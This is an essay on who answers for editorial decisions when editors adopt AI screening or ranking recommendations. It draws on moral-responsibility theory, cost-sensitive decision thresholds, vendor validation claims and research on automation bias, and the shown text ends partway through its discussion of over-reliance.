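# Who answers for an editorial decision when an editor adopts an AI tool's recommendation

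## What editorial recommendation tools do, and what it means to answer for a decision

An editorial recommendation tool is software that scores, ranks or comments on manuscripts or news stories to help an editor decide what to do with them. Academic journals, newsrooms and book publishers all use such tools. The editor normally makes the final decision, either by adopting the tool's recommendation or by setting it aside. Sometimes an adopted recommendation is wrong and somebody asks for an explanation. At least three parties have contributed to the outcome: the editor, the publisher that gave the editor the tool, and the vendor that built or supplied it. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and publishing bodies have all written about who should answer for such decisions, but they do not all mean the same thing by "answer".

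### The decisions that tools inform

When a paper is submitted to a journal, an editor first looks it over and may reject it without sending it to outside reviewers, which publishers call a desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor chooses reviewers who are experts in the field and uses their reports to decide whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Alongside these decisions, integrity checks screen for copied text, manipulated images and submissions from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

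Journals now use software in many parts of editorial work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) is a nonprofit membership organisation that sets standards for journals. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021) lists many uses: matching a paper to a journal, judging whether it falls within the journal's scope, suggesting reviewers, grading the language, detecting overlap with earlier texts, and assessing the experimental design and the statistics. One system often does several of these jobs. Swaak's *‘We’re All Using It’* (2023) describes an in-house assistant at the Swiss publisher Frontiers that gives each manuscript a "suitability score" with a list of journals where it might fit, and a language score that indicates how much copy-editing it needs. The assistant also searches for undisclosed ties between an author and a proposed reviewer.

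Many journals handle submissions through ScholarOne Manuscripts, which the company Silverchair runs. In July 2026 Silverchair launched an optional Editor AI Console for the system (Silverchair, 2026). The console uses a large language model to summarize a manuscript's methodology, ethical considerations and "publication readiness", and editors can read and rewrite the model's instructions. Slides from ScholarOne (2026) list the complaints behind the product: editors lose hours to out-of-scope papers, desk rejections are inconsistent across journals, and researchers wait too long to hear that their papers are unsuitable. According to the product page for Silverchair's *Editor AI Console*, the tool is for initial screening, which determines which submissions get a closer look. Silverchair has also built in Alchemist Review, a manuscript-analysis tool from a company called Hum, whose chief executive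 complained that editors spend half an hour on papers that deserve a desk rejection in sixty seconds. In sixty seconds an editor can read a score and perhaps an abstract, but not a paper.

In newsrooms, editors decide which stories to feature and where to put them. Editors at The New York Times used to pick by hand the 50 to 60 stories on the home page each day, according to the American Press Institute's *The New York Times lays out how editorially-driven algorithms influence its homepage*. For some parts of the page, the paper now gathers a pool of candidate stories and ranks them, and either step can be manual or automatic. A Times data scientist, writing for Nieman Lab, described a "pinning" function that lets editors override the ranking and fix an important story at the top. Another newsroom tool, Sophi, recommends when to publish a story and where to place it. The Journalism.co.uk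 article *I am an editor, what can AI do for me* describes staff confirming its recommendations or overriding them by hand. Editors at one paper went against its recommendations on a large scale by cutting back on Donald Trump stories, which drew big audiences, because the coverage was crowding out other subjects.

Book publishers mostly want help with unsolicited manuscripts. The software company Trilogy sells a tool that scores a manuscript's sales potential from 0 to 100 by comparing its content with the sales of bestsellers in the genre over twenty years. It also predicts a reader rating of one to five stars, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trilogy Launches AI-Powered Manuscript Assessment Tool for Publishers*. Watkins Media, a British publisher, handles submissions with software from the start-up Storywise. Storywise advertises synopses, comparable titles and critiques, but people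 still choose what to publish, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Publishing in 2025* (2025). When Angry Robot Books announced in April 2024 that it would sort submissions with Storywise, writers objected so strongly that it quickly dropped the plan, Publishers Lunch reported.

### Rules, recommendations and automated decisions

These tools differ in how much they leave to the editor. At one end are rule-based automatic steps, in which the system applies an explicit rule that developers wrote in advance. COPE's examples are a system that emails a reminder to an author who is late with a revision and one that holds back a manuscript because a required file is missing. Neither step involves or requires a judgment of the paper's merits.

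A recommendation is different because it goes to a person who can refuse it. Software trained on a large body of data, rather than programmed with explicit rules, might list suitable reviewers for the editor to choose from. Or it might detect a recognisable face in a figure, find no consent form, and refer the case to the editor.

In an automated decision, the same kind of output takes effect without human intervention. COPE gives two examples. In one, software predicts which of a publisher's journals best fits a manuscript, and the system assigns the manuscript there. In the other, a text-overlap program returns a high figure, and the system rejects the paper for plagiarism without anyone checking what text overlaps.

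The overlap figure could equally well have gone to an editor. Whether a tool's output is a recommendation or an automated decision therefore depends on the journal's procedure, and the software may be identical in both cases. A journal could move from recommendations to automated decisions without buying anything new if its editors stopped opening the reports behind the figures, even if they still pressed the button to issue each decision.

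Having a human make the final decision also does not guarantee that more human judgment went into it. The Columbia Journalism Review described a home-page system in which reporters and editors gave each finished story a news value from 1 to 5 and a short, medium or long lifetime. An algorithm then placed the story without an editor approving its position. Somebody who knew the story had still judged its importance, whereas an editor who accepts a score for a paper she has not read has not judged the paper herself.

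COPE published its document for discussion, not as formal policy, and before ChatGPT appeared. It is still in use, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) pointed to it as training material for editors. Its categories are clear in principle, but an author who receives a decision may have no way to apply them. Megan Fritts, a philosopher at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, told Swaak about a rejection she and a co-author received after hearing nothing for about a month. According to the email, the journal based its decision on an automated plagiarism report that showed a 42 percent match. The matching text was Fritts's own doctoral dissertation, which she had uploaded to a scholarly database but never formally published. She believes a human being would have looked into the match and recognised it. The system may have rejected the paper by itself, or an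 editor may have seen the figure and accepted the result. The email is consistent with either explanation, and nobody replied when Fritts wrote to the editors to ask for a second look.

### A sound paper, rejected

An invented case avoids that uncertainty. A publisher licenses a screening tool from a vendor for one of its journals. A researcher submits a paper, and the tool gives it a low score, adds a short comment and recommends desk rejection. The editor has a long queue. She reads the score, the comment and the abstract, and rejects the paper.

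The paper is sound, and competent reviewers would have recommended publishing it. The author gets a standard rejection letter and writes back to ask why. When the editor tries to answer, she can say little more than what the tool recommended.

This was an adopted recommendation, since a person made the decision and could have decided differently. Five large publishers, which together have more than 7,700 journals, told Swaak that editors remain responsible and accountable in such cases. That may be right, but the author learns little from it, because his "why?" contains several questions and "responsible" could be the answer to any of them.

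### Whose decision, whose reasons, whose fault

The author may want to know whose decision this was. The philosopher Gary Watson called this side of responsibility attributability, in 1996 work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's own value judgments. To borrow an example from Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024), a lenient judge makes lenient decisions, so we can learn something about the judge from them. If the editor cares more about original questions than about polished prose, but the tool marked the paper down for its prose, the author learns nothing about her as an editor from the rejection.

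The author may also want reasons. Answerability means being open to a demand for reasons and able to explain and justify the decision. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker added it to Watson's pair and argued that a complete theory needs all three notions. The reasons must tell the author what was wrong with the paper, and "The tool gave your paper a low score" explains only how the rejection came about.

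Accountability, in Watson's sense, concerns the demands we make of one another and our adverse response when someone fails to meet them. Here it means being rightly subject to blame, sanction or a duty to repair the damage. Because blame can hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that philosophers usually think a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing and what might follow. Most add that ignorance does not excuse her if it is her own fault. The editor was free to send the paper out for review, and she did not know that it was sound, so whether she deserves blame depends largely on whether she should have found out.

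These questions often have the same answer. If the editor had read the whole paper and misjudged it, the rejection would be hers, she could defend it, though poorly, and any complaint should go to her. Zeiser points out that the questions can also have different answers, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision, or when someone who relied on an opaque system can't justify the result but still deserves blame for carelessness.

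They separate this way in the invented case. The editor made the decision in the sense that she pressed the button, but the software weighed the considerations, and she may never have seen what they were. It is therefore doubtful that the rejection expresses her values, though what would make an adopted recommendation her own is disputed. Possibly nobody has reasons for the rejection. The vendor's engineers may be able to reconstruct how the software arrived at the score, but they cannot tell the author why this journal should turn down this paper. The editor could still be to blame for not reading further, and the publisher could owe the author a fresh review whether or not anyone there was to blame.

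If the publisher instead instructs its editors to reject every paper below a certain score, the decision begins to look like the publisher's, even though the author would receive the same letter. A manager could justify the policy, and the editor has much less control.

In a reply that reuses Shoemaker's title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) rejects the division of moral responsibility into three kinds and argues that answerability is the only kind. On her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about reasons, because it makes sense to ask for a justification only of those things. She thinks attributability without answerability is not responsibility. For example, obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal of a person's behaviour, but we do not call someone with the disorder a coward for staying indoors out of a fear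 of contamination, because we reserve that word for people whom we could ask to defend their judgments.

Smith's argument about accountability starts from one of Shoemaker's examples. George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. Shoemaker concludes that George is answerable but not accountable, because Martha seeks no sanction. Smith imagines that Martha eventually gets angry and tells him so. Her anger changes nothing about George or what he did, so it would be odd if it gave him a new kind of responsibility. Likewise, an editor's responsibility cannot depend on whether the author accepts the decision or complains to the publisher.

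This seems a good argument about moral responsibility, but a weaker reason to stop asking the questions separately, since an author may have to go to one person for an explanation and another to have his paper reconsidered. "Answerable" is also ambiguous here. In Smith's sense the editor is plainly answerable, because relying on the score reflected her judgment that it was reason enough, and the author can ask her to defend that judgment. But the author cares about whether she can defend it adequately, and she can be answerable in Smith's sense even if she can't.

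Scholars of public administration use "accountability" in another sense, which includes giving reasons. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a superior, a professional body or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

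By this standard, a journal could be open about its tool and still not be accountable. If it printed the score in every rejection letter, authors would know more, but nobody would have to defend anything to them. The author in the invented case can ask his question, but he cannot make the editor reply or impose consequences for a poor reply, so he is a weak forum on his own. A complaints procedure at the publisher could do both, since Bovens allows the consequences to come from someone other than the forum.

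Bovens also describes four ways to decide who should appear as the actor when many people contributed to an outcome. The forum can hold the whole organisation answerable, here the publisher. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below, so that the editor-in-chief takes the blame in public and deals with her staff in private. It can pick any member of the group, such as anyone on the editorial board, or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens thinks this last approach is the fairest for imposing sanctions, but it requires the forum to find out who did what, which he notes is hard for outsiders. He devised the scheme for public bodies and their officials. The vendor is a separate company from the publisher, so holding the editor-in-chief or any member of the editorial board answerable would not hold the vendor to account.

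## How a recommendation is produced and which value judgments it carries

The low score in the invented case resulted from choices people made long before the paper arrived. They chose which past papers the software would learn from, what it would predict about a new one, how low a score had to be before the tool advised rejection, and what the editor would see on her screen. Some of these people may never have worked for the journal.

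### What the software learns to predict

The older way to build a screening tool is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new items from examples that people have already sorted. In *AI-assisted peer review* (2021), Checco, Bracciale and colleagues did this with about 3,300 papers from three computing and engineering conferences. They reduced each paper to its word frequencies, readability scores, and details such as the number of pages, the file size and the ratio of text to images. A small neural network then learned which of these features went with good review outcomes, but it had no way to check whether a paper's argument was sound.

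For one conference, the network correctly predicted acceptance or rejection for 74 percent of papers it had not been trained on, where guessing would have been right about half the time. For the other two, the researchers found no pattern linking a paper's content to the final decision, so they predicted the reviewers' average score instead. That substitution was reasonable in an experiment but would matter more in a working tool, because predicting reviewers' scores and predicting editors' decisions will give different results for every paper on which the editors overruled the reviewers.

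Checco and colleagues offer two explanations for why such superficial features worked. Badly presented papers may also tend to be worse in substance, or poor presentation may prejudice reviewers, which would particularly hurt authors who write in a second language. The 74 percent is compatible with both. If the second explanation is right, a journal that screened papers this way would turn its reviewers' prejudice into a rule. An early version of the network even counted certain first names in a paper's favour. The researchers also warn that software trained on old decisions is conservative, so it could keep marking down papers from countries whose research has since improved.

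Word counts are now dated, but developers still train newer models on editorial records. In *FirstPass*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 3,668 review histories from *Nature Communications*, which publishes its reviewers' reports. The model predicted whether a paper went through two rounds of review or at least three. It was right in 80.5 percent of test cases, compared with 65.4 percent for always giving the more common answer. Singh and colleagues describe this as predicting editorial outcomes, but they used the number of rounds as a substitute because almost none of the records contained a decision letter. Every paper in the collection had been published, so the data included no rejected papers. The model also received the reviewers' reports, which an editor does not have at the screening stage. It is intended for authors preparing a submission, and its 80.5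 percent accuracy is not evidence about desk rejection.

### Scores from a language model

A publisher can use a general-purpose language model without training it, by giving it the manuscript and a prompt, meaning written instructions. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of bias, uses a short prompt that instructs the model to act as an editor at a top general science journal and rate a paper's quality from 1 to 100, taking in novelty, rigour, correctness, clarity and contribution. The prompt does not specify how much each criterion should count. With a second prompt, the model returns only a 1 to desk-reject or a 0 to proceed. Anyone who used that second prompt at a journal would leave both the weighing of the criteria and the cut-off to the model.

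Silverchair's Editor AI Console takes in the journal's aims and scope before it analyses a manuscript, and editors can rewrite its prompts. Silverchair hopes that editors will share prompts across a publisher's journals. An editor who writes her own prompt has chosen the criteria, and an editor who borrows a colleague's prompt can at least read the criteria in it. But editing a prompt does not change what the underlying model learned in training.

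Alchemist Review has more of its criteria built in. According to the publishers' association ALPSP (2025), Hum added a Fit Score to the tool in December 2025. The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines novelty, relevance to the journal's scope, scientific rigour and significance, with an explanation for each. Information Today's *IOP Publishing Explores Expanded Use of Alchemist Review for Editorial Workflows* describes how the tool grew out of a joint project with IOP Publishing. Other publishers' journals that license it may therefore be applying criteria that IOP helped to shape.

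An AI tool's "significance" score may not measure significance. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from finance conferences held in 2024, after the model's training data ended. It scored each paper for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and gave an overall mark. The researchers then checked which of 276 papers appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. Papers with an overall mark one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to be published there, a gain of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5 percent. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. The newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

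Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a guide advising referees to concentrate on importance. Its originality and significance scores remained uninformative, and its overall mark stopped predicting publication. An editor who writes in her prompt that originality matters to her journal may therefore still get an originality score that has little to do with her own judgment of it. The experiment covered finance, with a small check on accounting papers, and did not test either company's product. Human referees also disagree widely about importance. Still, two of the four parts of the Fit Score closely resemble the originality and significance scores that were uninformative here.

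AI review scores can mislead because models use the scale differently. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared human and machine scores for 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The human average was 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, both averaged 7.9. GPT-5's scores tended to rise and fall with the human ones (a correlation of 0.62), but the other two models gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same scores. A score of 7 therefore means little until someone has checked which papers get a 7 from that model, and a vendor that switches models may change what every score means.

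Another choice is whether the model should see the authors' names. *The Price of Submission* (2026) compares two evaluations in which language models could separate stronger papers from weaker ones. Names and affiliations affected the scores in one evaluation, while affiliation had little effect in the other. A vendor or publisher that anticipates the problem can avoid it by removing the names first.

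### Clicks as the target

News recommenders often predict what readers will do rather than what editors would have done. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, studied one in a field experiment that began in December 2017 at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. Each time a reader opened the home page, the site randomly showed one of two versions. One showed the articles in the editor's order. The other kept the editor's first three articles and let an algorithm fill the fourth slot from the roughly 80 that editors had put on the page. The algorithm used the reader's past clicks and other readers' current clicks to estimate which category of news the reader was most likely to click on. No editor approved its choice, so the decision was automated, although people had selected the articles it could choose from.

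In a plain comparison, the algorithm's version got 1.1 percent fewer clicks on the fourth slot. When the researchers compared each reader's visits with the same reader's other visits, it got about 4 percent more. They suspect that the first figure averages over large differences between readers, since the system knew little about many of them. The editor did better with people who had up to three earlier visits, but the algorithm's choice drew 18.5 percent more clicks from people with 50. The editor also did better on days of surprising news, such as turns in Germany's coalition talks. The algorithm fell 11 percent behind during six days when a coding error cut it off from fresh data about readers. In the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), Peukert, Sen and Claussen calculate that the best mix of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 percent.

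Whether the average is positive or negative depends on the method of comparison, so it would help to know whether the researchers chose their method in advance. The trial's registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019), cannot show this because it dates from more than a year after the experiment ended. Kizielewicz (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, reports that the researchers also tested only one algorithm and caution that their findings may hold only for news sites funded by advertising.

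A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured success in clicks, which the algorithm was designed to increase. Claussen and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the site's editors also tended to give home-page space to subjects that drew clicks. But they found that the algorithm narrowed the range of subjects each reader clicked on. An editor who wants readers to come across news they would not have looked for would count that as a loss, and it could happen while clicks rose. The editors who cut back on popular Trump stories against Sophi's recommendations made that sort of judgment.

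### Where to draw the line

A score becomes a recommendation when somebody sets a threshold. Let p be the probability that a paper merits review, a the cost of reviewing an unfit paper, and b the cost of rejecting a fit one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting the paper is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pb. Sending it out is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Rejection costs less when

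pb < (1 − p)a, which is the same as p < a/(a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, b = a and the threshold is 0.5. If losing a fit paper is nine times as bad as wasting a review, b = 9a and the threshold is 0.1. A journal with a threshold of 0.5 rejects a paper that has a 30 percent chance of meriting review, while a journal with a threshold of 0.1 sends it out, although they have the same evidence and neither has made an error of fact. Whoever sets b/a has made an editorial judgment, whether they are the editor, a manager at the publisher or an engineer at the vendor.

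The rule comes from Elkan (2001). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* notes that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a journal can have good reason to send out for review a paper that will probably fail.

Often nobody makes this judgment deliberately. Standard learning methods aim to maximize accuracy and so, Elkan explains, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. The software library scikit-learn has the same default, which its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls "most likely not optimal". A journal that keeps the default treats a wasted review as just as bad as a lost paper, even if nobody on its staff believes that. A journal that rejects the lowest-scoring 60 percent because it is short of reviewers has also set a ratio between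 these two harms without stating it.

The ratio depends on whose losses count. Wasted reviews burden reviewers and the journal. A wrongful rejection mainly harms the author, who loses months and has to submit elsewhere, but it also harms readers to a lesser extent. A publisher that considered only its own losses would probably set b too low.

The right ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. *CitePrism* (2026) presents a tool that looks for irrelevant citations in a manuscript. At the chosen threshold, it flagged all 21 citations that a human had marked as irrelevant, along with 29 that were fine. The paper argues that missing a bad citation may be worse than checking a few extra, and says that the threshold depends on policy and field. More than half the flags were false alarms, which is tolerable if an editor only has to look at a reference, but far too many if flags lead to desk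 rejections.

The formula also needs an actual probability, and a Fit Score of 5 out of 10 does not mean that p is 0.5. Even a probability that is sound for one journal may be wrong for another. Suppose a vendor trains its software on a collection in which half the papers merited review, and the software gives a new paper a p of 0.5. At a journal where only 30 percent of submissions merit review, Elkan's correction lowers p to 0.3, assuming that fit and unfit papers otherwise look the same in the collection and at the journal.

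Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter through choices made inside the design of a learning program, as well as through its data and the decisions people base on it. On her view, the vendor does not supply a neutral probability to which only the journal adds values. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some arguments for this view are too quick, because designers often have purely epistemic reasons for their choices, meaning reasons to do with getting the answer right. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice brings in other value judgments. The screening tools support this point, because "getting the answer right" has no definite meaning until someone has decided whether the answer is a reviewer's score, an editor's decision or the number of review rounds.

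### A thousand submissions

The journal in the invented case receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 merit review. The tool sorts them as follows.

| | Merit review | Do not merit review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises rejection | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Tool does not advise rejection | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 rejection flags, 630 are right, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 95 percent of them are right. But the tool also advises rejecting 30 papers that deserve review, one in ten of all such papers, and one of those 30 came from the researcher who wrote to ask why.

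The volume of rejections is realistic, since *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) puts desk rejections at 40 to 70 percent of decisions at many business and management journals. High rejection rates also make a tool look better. At this journal, flags assigned at random would be right 70 percent of the time, so the tool's 95 percent should be compared with 70 percent, not zero. If 700 of the 1,000 papers merited review and the tool made errors at the same rates, only 79 percent of its flags would be right.

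Whether the editor should adopt every flag depends on b/a. Compared with sending all 1,000 papers out for review, adopting every flag avoids 630 wasted reviews and loses 30 good papers. That is a gain if 630a is greater than 30b, which means losing a good paper is less than 21 times as bad as wasting a review. Many editors would probably accept that trade-off. They could also read more of a flagged paper before rejecting it, but then the comparison has to include the time they spend reading.

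### What agreement with editors can prove

Nobody can look up which papers truly merited review, so vendors compare their tools' scores with what editors did. Hum ran 558 submitted manuscripts through Alchemist Review and reports that editors rejected or redirected 98.7 percent of those scoring below 5. It calls this rate of agreement a correlation and concludes that a low score is "almost never wrong". The company does not say how many papers scored below 5 or what share of all 558 papers the editors turned away. Without those figures, a publisher cannot tell how much better than chance the tool performed or how many rejected papers it failed to flag.

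The comparison is also circular, because a low score counts as a success even if the editor was wrong to reject the paper. In the invented case, an editor who adopted all 660 flags would produce 100 percent agreement, including on the 30 mistakes. Hum does not say whether the editors in its test had already seen the scores. Such mistakes rarely come to light, because a journal gets no reviewers' reports on the papers it desk-rejects. If a vendor then trained its next version on the journal's decisions, the training data would include the 30 sound papers as examples of what to reject.

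Hum responds to the objection that agreement is the wrong test by arguing that editors decide whether a manuscript belongs in their particular journal, at this moment and for their readers, and that the tool assesses the same thing. This seems right for scope, because editors largely determine what a journal is for, so their past decisions are about the best evidence available. The argument is less convincing for rigour, which is also part of the Fit Score, because a sound method remains sound even if editors keep rejecting papers that use it. A new editor who wants to change the journal's direction could also find that the scores reflect her predecessor's taste.

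The company also describes a narrow aim, which is to identify papers that will not be accepted, with an expert confirming each decision. Agreement with editors' decisions is a fair test of that forecast. But a forecast that editors will reject a paper gives them no reason to reject it. To find out whether flagged papers deserve rejection, a journal could send a random sample of them to reviewers who do not know the scores. Reviewers make mistakes too, but the tool would not have influenced them.

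### What the editor sees

The editor sees all of this as a few lines on a screen. Silverchair advertises that Alchemist Review inside ScholarOne will show editors a paper's fit, quality and integrity "before they've invested a single minute of editorial time". The editor therefore reads the assessment before the paper. Checco and colleagues worried that even a tool that only points out possible problems could lead reviewers to give those problems more weight.

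An explanation beside the score may not help much. To explain their network's predictions, Checco and colleagues used a technique that makes small changes to a document and records which ones affect the result. The absence of the word "decoding" counted against one paper, probably because so many of the training papers were about decoding. No editor could give an author that reason. Language models write comments that sound much more like reasons, which an editor could paste into a letter. But when GPT-4o wrote a full referee report on every paper in Lu and colleagues' experiment, its originality scores were still uninformative.

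In the invented case, the editor's screen does not show what the software was predicting, who chose the threshold, or that one in 22 flagged papers deserves review. Seeing that last figure might persuade her to read further, although how often editors check a flag depends on more than knowing its accuracy.

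## Why people over-rely on automated advice, and what reduces it

An editor who works from a tool's recommendations can make two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as rejecting a sound paper because the tool gave it a low score. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it, such as sending a hopeless paper to reviewers because it scored well. In the invented case, an editor who always followed the tool's advice would make 30 errors of commission and 70 of omission over the journal's 1,000 submissions.

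Psychologists studied both errors in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report an experiment with pilots. They call either error automation bias when people make it because they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

An error counts as automation bias only if there was evidence against the advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised this evidence with proper effort. They exclude cases in which the system's design or an unreasonable workload put the evidence out of practical reach. In the invented case, the evidence was the paper itself, which the editor could have opened. If her queue was too long for her to read it, then her mistake was not automation bias on this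 definition, and the problem lies with whoever set her workload.

An editor over-relies on an AI tool only if she could have done better with the time she had. If she adopts all 660 rejection flags, she will wrongly reject 30 papers, but that may still be better than sending every paper out for review.

### The engine fire

The best-known example of automation bias comes from a flight simulator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent of them did so, compared with 25 percent of pilots who used a traditional checklist. The result comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which used data from a larger NASA study. In that study, twelve airline crews flew with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*). One electronic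 version required the crew to acknowledge each item, while the other marked items as complete automatically.

The percentages are based on small numbers of crews. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, analysed video of the same flights. Just after take-off from San Francisco, a fire warning came on for nine seconds and both engines lost performance, the right one much more than the left. One of the four crews with a paper checklist mistakenly shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight crews with an electronic one. Five out of eight is 62.5 percent, so the 75 percent presumably refers to three of the four crews that used one of the electronic versions.

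With so few crews, luck could explain the difference. If the checklists made no difference and six of the twelve crews were going to shut down the wrong engine anyway, there would be a 27 percent chance that no more than one of those six was in the paper group. Segal points out that the original analysis included no rigorous statistical test. He also reports that an experienced pilot observing from the cockpit rated the crews with the fully automatic checklist highest for communication and decision-making, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the paper crews. The engine fire illustrates automation bias, but it cannot show how common the bias is.

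### An aid that people knew to be fallible

Larger experiments give better evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes one in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

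The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others. The aid caused new errors but prevented more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found something similar for AI when they pooled 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A publisher might reasonably accept new errors if there are fewer errors in total. But the new errors can affect different people, and the author in the invented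 case might have had his paper reviewed if the journal had never bought the tool.

Skitka's students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 percent. A publisher therefore cannot use editors' stated trust in a tool to judge whether they over-rely on it.

Behavioural measures of over-reliance are hard to compare when studies divide by different totals. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7 percent, an expert abandoned a correct estimate to follow wrong advice. The students in Skitka's experiment followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. The two figures are not comparable, because the 7 percent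 is a share of all estimates made with AI, while the 65 percent is a share of only the cases in which the aid was wrong.

The same choice could make an editor look careful or careless, depending on which papers are used to calculate her error rate. If the editor in the invented case adopts every flag, she wrongly rejects 3 percent of all submissions, 4.5 percent of flagged papers, and 100 percent of the sound papers that the tool flagged. Only the last figure measures how often she follows the tool when it wrongly flags a paper.

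### Saved effort and misplaced trust

One explanation of automation bias is that people want to avoid the work of checking. Once they have an automated answer, they may stop looking for other evidence, even if they have no particular faith in the machine. The other explanation is that people trust the machine too much, so they may side with it even after looking at contrary evidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues think people sometimes follow advice without checking it, which they call weak automation bias, and sometimes follow it despite having seen evidence that it is wrong, which they call strong automation bias. The editor who read only the score, the comment and the abstract would be an example of the weak form. She would be an example of the strong form if she had read the paper, thought it was good and rejected it anyway because of the score.

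Skitka tested the two explanations with written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and participants could see how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer, and in the aeroplane scenario they followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in her flight experiments had not looked at the gauges, and would probably have given them proper weight if they had.

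When participants in the scenarios followed wrong instructions, some of what looked like deference to the aid may have been a preference for action. They tended to act when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, unless acting carried a risk for them, and automated instructions usually tell people to act.

The evidence for the strong form is more recent. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had made their own assessments, and in 67 cases they adopted AI advice that contradicted those assessments. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among participants who thought the stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated in the control group, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled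 as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, so being unsure of your own judgment doesn't by itself justify deferring to a generally good system. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few people whose income varies as this applicant's does. He defers to it anyway because it has usually been right, although his self-doubt doesn't make it any better at judging this applicant.

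That seems right about the loan officer, who knows of a specific reason to distrust the score. It is less clear that the pathologists were biased. Of the 67 changes they made to agree with the AI, 29 improved the estimate and 38 worsened it, a split that could easily arise by chance. Their deference did not help on balance, but they may have been unable to tell good advice from bad. An editor who knows that a tool marks down papers by people writing in a second language is more like the loan officer.

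### Track record, workload and a sense of responsibility

People often expect a machine to be good before they have used it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human one. A good record then strengthens that expectation. Experience in the job does not reliably protect against over-reliance. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

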